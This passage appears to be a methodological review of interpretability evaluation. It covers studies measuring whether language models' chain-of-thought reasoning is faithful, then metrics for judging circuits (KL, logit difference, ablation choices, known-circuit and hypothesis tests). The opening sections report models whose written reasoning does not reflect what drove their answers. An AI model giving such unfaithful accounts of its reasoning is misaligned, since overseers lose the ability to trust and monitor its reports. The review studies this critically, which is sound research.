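Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task that models cannot easily solve without reasoning. A model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down what each box contains after every swap. Xin replaced one of these written states with a wrong one and checked whether the model's later steps and answer followed from the wrong state.

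The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the change 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97–100% of the time. Larger models appeared more faithful, the opposite of what the same-answer test found for Llama 2. Much of this contrast comes from the difference in tasks. With four or more swaps, even the largest Qwen3 models did no better than chance without written steps, so their answers with and without reasoning would rarely agree.

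Accuracy again complicates the comparison. Across 25 models, the rate at which a model followed the change correlated at 0.99 with the share of runs in which it had tracked the boxes correctly up to that point. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only problems where those earlier steps were correct. Among the 12 more capable models from three families, larger models still followed the change more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

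Xin concludes that model size matters beyond correctness, but the control for correctness is incomplete. To follow a change, a model must also carry out the remaining swaps without a mistake, and smaller models probably make more mistakes on those swaps. When capable models did not follow the change, they usually produced a different wrong state. If models ignored what they had written, they would often return to the original, correct sequence, but no model did so in more than 6% of runs. Dividing each model's rate of following the change by its accuracy on the remaining steps would be a better test of whether size matters.

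Model size matters much less for whether a model reports what influenced it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model judged the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models, and the number of active parameters explained little of the variation (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Human judgments link faithfulness to accuracy in the opposite direction from the normalized same-answer test. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which contains human labels for the reasoning of four models, reports that higher accuracy on a dataset does not necessarily go with more faithful reasoning. The link is clearer for individual answers. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) counted these labels and found unfaithful reasoning behind 45% of wrong answers (233 of 514) and 14% of correct ones (107 of 789).

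Predicting that reasoning is unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.696. A standard metric, which deletes one step at a time and averages the absolute change in the answer's probability, scored 0.349, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so deleting the step changes little.

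The probability scale may contribute too, because it understates changes in very confident answers, and models are probably more confident when they are right.

Angdembay and colleagues evaluated each detection method separately on correct and incorrect answers instead of dividing by a normalizer. Among correct answers, a language-model judge scored 0.830, and the step-deletion metric was still inverted, at 0.333. Among incorrect answers, the judge's score fell to 0.679, and none of the other metrics was detectably better than chance.

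Separating correct answers from wrong ones would also make comparisons between models fairer. Suppose two models both have unfaithful reasoning behind 14% of their correct answers and 45% of their wrong ones, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their overall rates of unfaithful reasoning would be 17% and 30%, and the entire difference would come from accuracy.

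## Do the metrics pick the better circuit?

Comparing two circuits for the same task in the same model avoids most of these problems, because the circuits share their prompts and reference values. But the circuit with the higher score may still be the worse one. Geng and colleagues tested how often this happens when both circuits are the same size.

### A test with equal-sized circuits

They used fourteen tasks. Four involve pretrained models with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym prediction. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to use a circuit chosen in advance.

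In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited these circuits without a search algorithm, replacing between one component and 75% of them with the same number from outside the circuit. In the second, they used circuits found by four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared pairs of circuits found by the same method.

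They scored every circuit on 100 prompts by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. On another 100 prompts, they measured held-out agreement, which is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. In these held-out tests, they always resampled the activations outside the circuit, using three replacement prompts each time. A score misranks a pair of circuits if the circuit with the better score has the lower agreement.

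| Circuits compared | Ablation used for the score | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, all fourteen tasks | Resampling | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Edited, all fourteen tasks | Mean | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Edited, all fourteen tasks | Zero | 33.0% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| Discovered, pretrained models | Resampling | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Discovered, pretrained models | Mean | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
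| Discovered, pretrained models | Zero | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |

Normalization did not cause these errors, because dividing both circuits' scores by the same positive gap preserves their order. Using a different shared denominator would not remove the errors.

However, a score based on distance from 100% could change the order. Geng and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better even when it exceeds the full model's, so some of the errors for logit difference and probability difference may come from circuits that overshoot. Overshooting cannot explain the errors for KL, which penalizes any departure from the model's output.

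### How serious the errors are

Most errors under resampling are small. The next table covers KL on the four tasks with pretrained models. The loss is the percentage-point difference in held-out agreement between the two circuits of a misranked pair.

| Circuits and ablation | Pairs misranked | Median loss | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, resampling | 5.7% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
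| Edited, mean | 15.5% | 3.0 | 5.9% |
| Edited, zero | 32.1% | 14.1 | 21.0% |
| Discovered, resampling | 18.0% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Discovered, mean | 27.6% | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| Discovered, zero | 41.2% | 1.7 | 9.5% |

Under resampling, KL misranks discovered circuits about three times as often as edited ones, but serious errors are equally rare in both groups. The edited circuits differ widely in quality, so most pairs are easy to rank. On IOI, for example, average agreement falls from 99% when one edge is replaced to 48% when three quarters are. Circuits from the same search method are usually much closer in quality.

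Many of the small errors could be noise. On most of these tasks, agreement is based on 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so a loss of 0.7 points is two answers. If two circuits each matched the model 98% of the time in the long run and made their mistakes independently, their measured agreement would typically differ by 1.1 to 2.0 points by chance, depending on how much the three replacements for a prompt vary.

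Noise does not explain the results under zero ablation as easily. On Greater-Than, KL misranks 53% of the edited pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Among discovered circuits in pretrained models, 822 of the 5,316 pairs have equal agreement, so no score can misrank them. Excluding these pairs, KL picks the worse circuit 49% of the time under zero ablation, which is close to chance, and 21% of the time under resampling.

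Using several measures helps somewhat. If we pool the three ablations and again leave out pairs with equal agreement, KL alone misranks 34% of the discovered pairs in pretrained models. When all three measures rank the same circuit higher, that ranking is wrong 21% of the time.

The pooled rates also average over large differences between tasks. Under resampling, probability difference misranks 53% of the edited pairs on Docstring, and these errors make up 55% of its total. Without Docstring, its error rate would be 2.5% instead of 5.2%, lower than KL's 3.6% on the same thirteen tasks.

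The formula for probability difference may explain this. Suppose a Docstring circuit gives the correct argument name a probability of 0.2 and the wrong names a total of 0.4, so its probability difference is −0.2. A circuit that never predicts an argument name scores higher, at 0, even though it has lost the behavior.

### Is held-out agreement the right standard?

Calling these results errors assumes that the circuit with the higher held-out agreement is better. But that agreement also comes from an ablated model, and Geng and colleagues always resample when they measure it, which gives scores based on resampling an advantage over scores based on zero ablation. The 41.2% therefore shows that the two methods often favor different circuits, but not that zero ablation is wrong every time they do. If the researchers had measured agreement under zero ablation, scores based on resampling might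 have had the higher error rate.

Agreement also measures behavior, not mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. The mechanism is known in the InterpBench models they tested, yet on nine of the ten tasks, circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the intact model more often on average than the known circuit did. Choosing the circuit with the highest agreement would therefore often mean rejecting the known mechanism.

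On tasks where the model is usually right, a circuit can also have high agreement without reproducing the model's mistakes. In one IOI test set from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small makes 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time.

The published IOI circuit behaves similarly. With mean ablation, its gap-normalized logit difference is 95.6%, and the circuit reproduces 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. The paper then added attention heads at 63 combinations of head and token position. On the 26,000 prompts, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points because errors are rare.

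On Docstring, the gap-normalized score and the reproduction of errors favor different circuits:

| Docstring circuit, mean ablation | Gap-normalized score | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 8 heads | 102% | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Found by EAP-IG, 500 edges | 65% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The hand-found circuit is more useful for studying how the model succeeds, and the EAP-IG circuit for studying how it fails. But the circuits differ in size, so this is not a controlled comparison of search methods.

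Researchers have a similar disagreement about explanations that identify important words in an input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are sufficiency (whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction) and comprehensiveness (whether removing those words changes it).

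Suppose a model gives the review "great, wonderful, not dull" a 0.9 probability of being positive. The word "great" on its own also gets 0.9, so it is perfectly sufficient. But deleting "great" doesn't change the probability, because "wonderful" is still there. The word "not" on its own gets only 0.5, but deleting it lowers the probability to 0.6. So "great" is the better explanation by sufficiency, but "not" is better by comprehensiveness.

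Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is underspecified, so researchers have to justify their criterion by what the explanation is for. Their paper does not cover circuits, but the argument also applies to circuits. Someone who wants a circuit to produce the model's answers has good reason to use held-out agreement, while someone who wants it to reproduce the model's uncertainty has better reason to use KL.

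### Does the ablation cause the errors?

Geng and colleagues suspect that ablation distorts the inputs to the components that remain in the circuit. A circuit might then score well because it tolerates these distorted inputs, even though it reproduces the model's behavior less accurately.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits with a loss of at least 0.5 points that KL misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored some of the signals outside each circuit to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried ten random sets of signals at each of five sizes, from 80% down to 5% of the groups of connections they could restore. They counted a success if a set reversed the ranking on both kinds of prompts.

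The researchers succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups, which typically meant all the eligible connections into a single component. The reversals also carried over well to new prompts. At the 80% level, the researchers found a set that worked on the validation prompts for 92 pairs, and in all 92 the set also worked on the held-out prompts.

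This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher. The 96% is weaker evidence that distortion explains the errors, because each pair had up to 50 attempts to reverse it. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, would reverse about 95% of the pairs. The real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how much repeated attempts can raise the total.

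The experiment also lacks a matched control, which would restore signals in pairs that KL already ranks correctly and measure how often the ranking becomes wrong. If restoration broke correct rankings as often as it fixed wrong ones, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, but not that restoring signals tends to correct them. Restoration cannot serve as a better score on its own, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute.

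### Tests with a known circuit

With a known circuit, researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified, then measured how well each search method separated its edges from the others. The table compares these results with CMD, the average distance from a perfect score across circuit sizes, for IOI in GPT-2 small:

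| Search method | Area under the ROC curve, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge individually | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
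| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Patching each edge individually has the best CMD but the worst result on the known circuit, where it tends to rank edges outside the circuit above those inside. EAP with mean ablation does well on the known circuit but has a CMD about ten times that of EAP with corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues report both results for ten methods, and the two rankings are almost unrelated.

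This does not prove that CMD gives better scores to the wrong circuits, because the columns show results for different models. A method could suit GPT-2 small but not the specially trained model. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for individual patching because it is slow, and they point out that individual patching ignores how edges interact. Calculating CMD on the model with the known circuit would make the comparison much more informative. Even then, a method that works on a model trained to have a clean circuit might fail on one that learned the task from ordinary text.

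### Testing hypotheses about a circuit

Instead of assigning a percentage, researchers can test specific claims about a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other on roughly equal numbers of prompts.
2. Independence: after the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
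3. Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter more than most edges on randomly added paths.

Two circuits compiled into small transformers with Tracr passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

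The equivalence test can contradict a percentage because it ignores how far the circuit's output is from the model's on each prompt. A circuit with 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt fails because the model always does slightly better, while a circuit with 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half passes. The test is still useful for finding a consistent bias.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence when there are few prompts, because a circuit passes if the test detects no difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences.

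### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues also compare each circuit with 100 random circuits. This shows whether a score is unusual for a circuit of that kind, which the percentage alone cannot show. A score of 75% is unimpressive if most random circuits of the same size reach 70%, but remarkable if they stay near 0%.

The percentile is the share of random circuits that the circuit beats. The z-score measures its distance from their average in standard deviations:

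z = (circuit's score − average score of random circuits) / standard deviation of random circuits' scores

Gap normalization does not change the z-score or the percentile, as long as all circuits have the same positive gap. The lower reference cancels in the numerator of the z-score, and dividing by the gap scales the numerator and denominator equally. The percentile depends only on the order of the scores, which normalization does not change.

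Both numbers depend instead on how researchers choose the random circuits. Suppose the circuit from the running example, with a logit difference of 2.0 and a gap-normalized score of 75%, is compared with three invented populations of the same size:

| Random circuits | Average logit difference | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges drawn from the whole model | −0.9 | 0.1 | 29 |
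| Complete paths from input to output | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| The original circuit with a fifth of its edges replaced | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Random circuits are easy to beat when their edges are drawn independently, because a small set of edges may contain no complete path from input to output, in which case the circuit behaves much like the corrupted run. Shi and colleagues make their comparison harder by building random circuits from complete paths.

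They also vary the size of the random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because even random circuits this large would nearly always lack some of the important edges. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of selection, a random circuit would contain every edge of a given 100-edge circuit only 0.003% of the time.

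Comparisons with random circuits also depend on the ablation method. Shi and colleagues tested whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one. When they used matched corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation, and they concluded that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

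If a circuit beats all of 100 independent random edge sets of the same size, its percentile is perfect, but up to 3% of such sets could still do better, at 95% confidence. The percentile also cannot rank circuits that all beat every random set, because they get the same score.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the prompts contained rare, common or very common words. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The paper found no reliable evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Several circuits can therefore perform about equally well, so a small difference in score is a poor reason to call one of them the true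 mechanism.

Comparisons at equal size also require running both circuits the same way. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each component that sends a selected edge, instead of only the selected edges. In the Pythia experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit evaluated with the extra edges would have an unfair advantage over random circuits evaluated without them, even if both nominally had the same number of edges.
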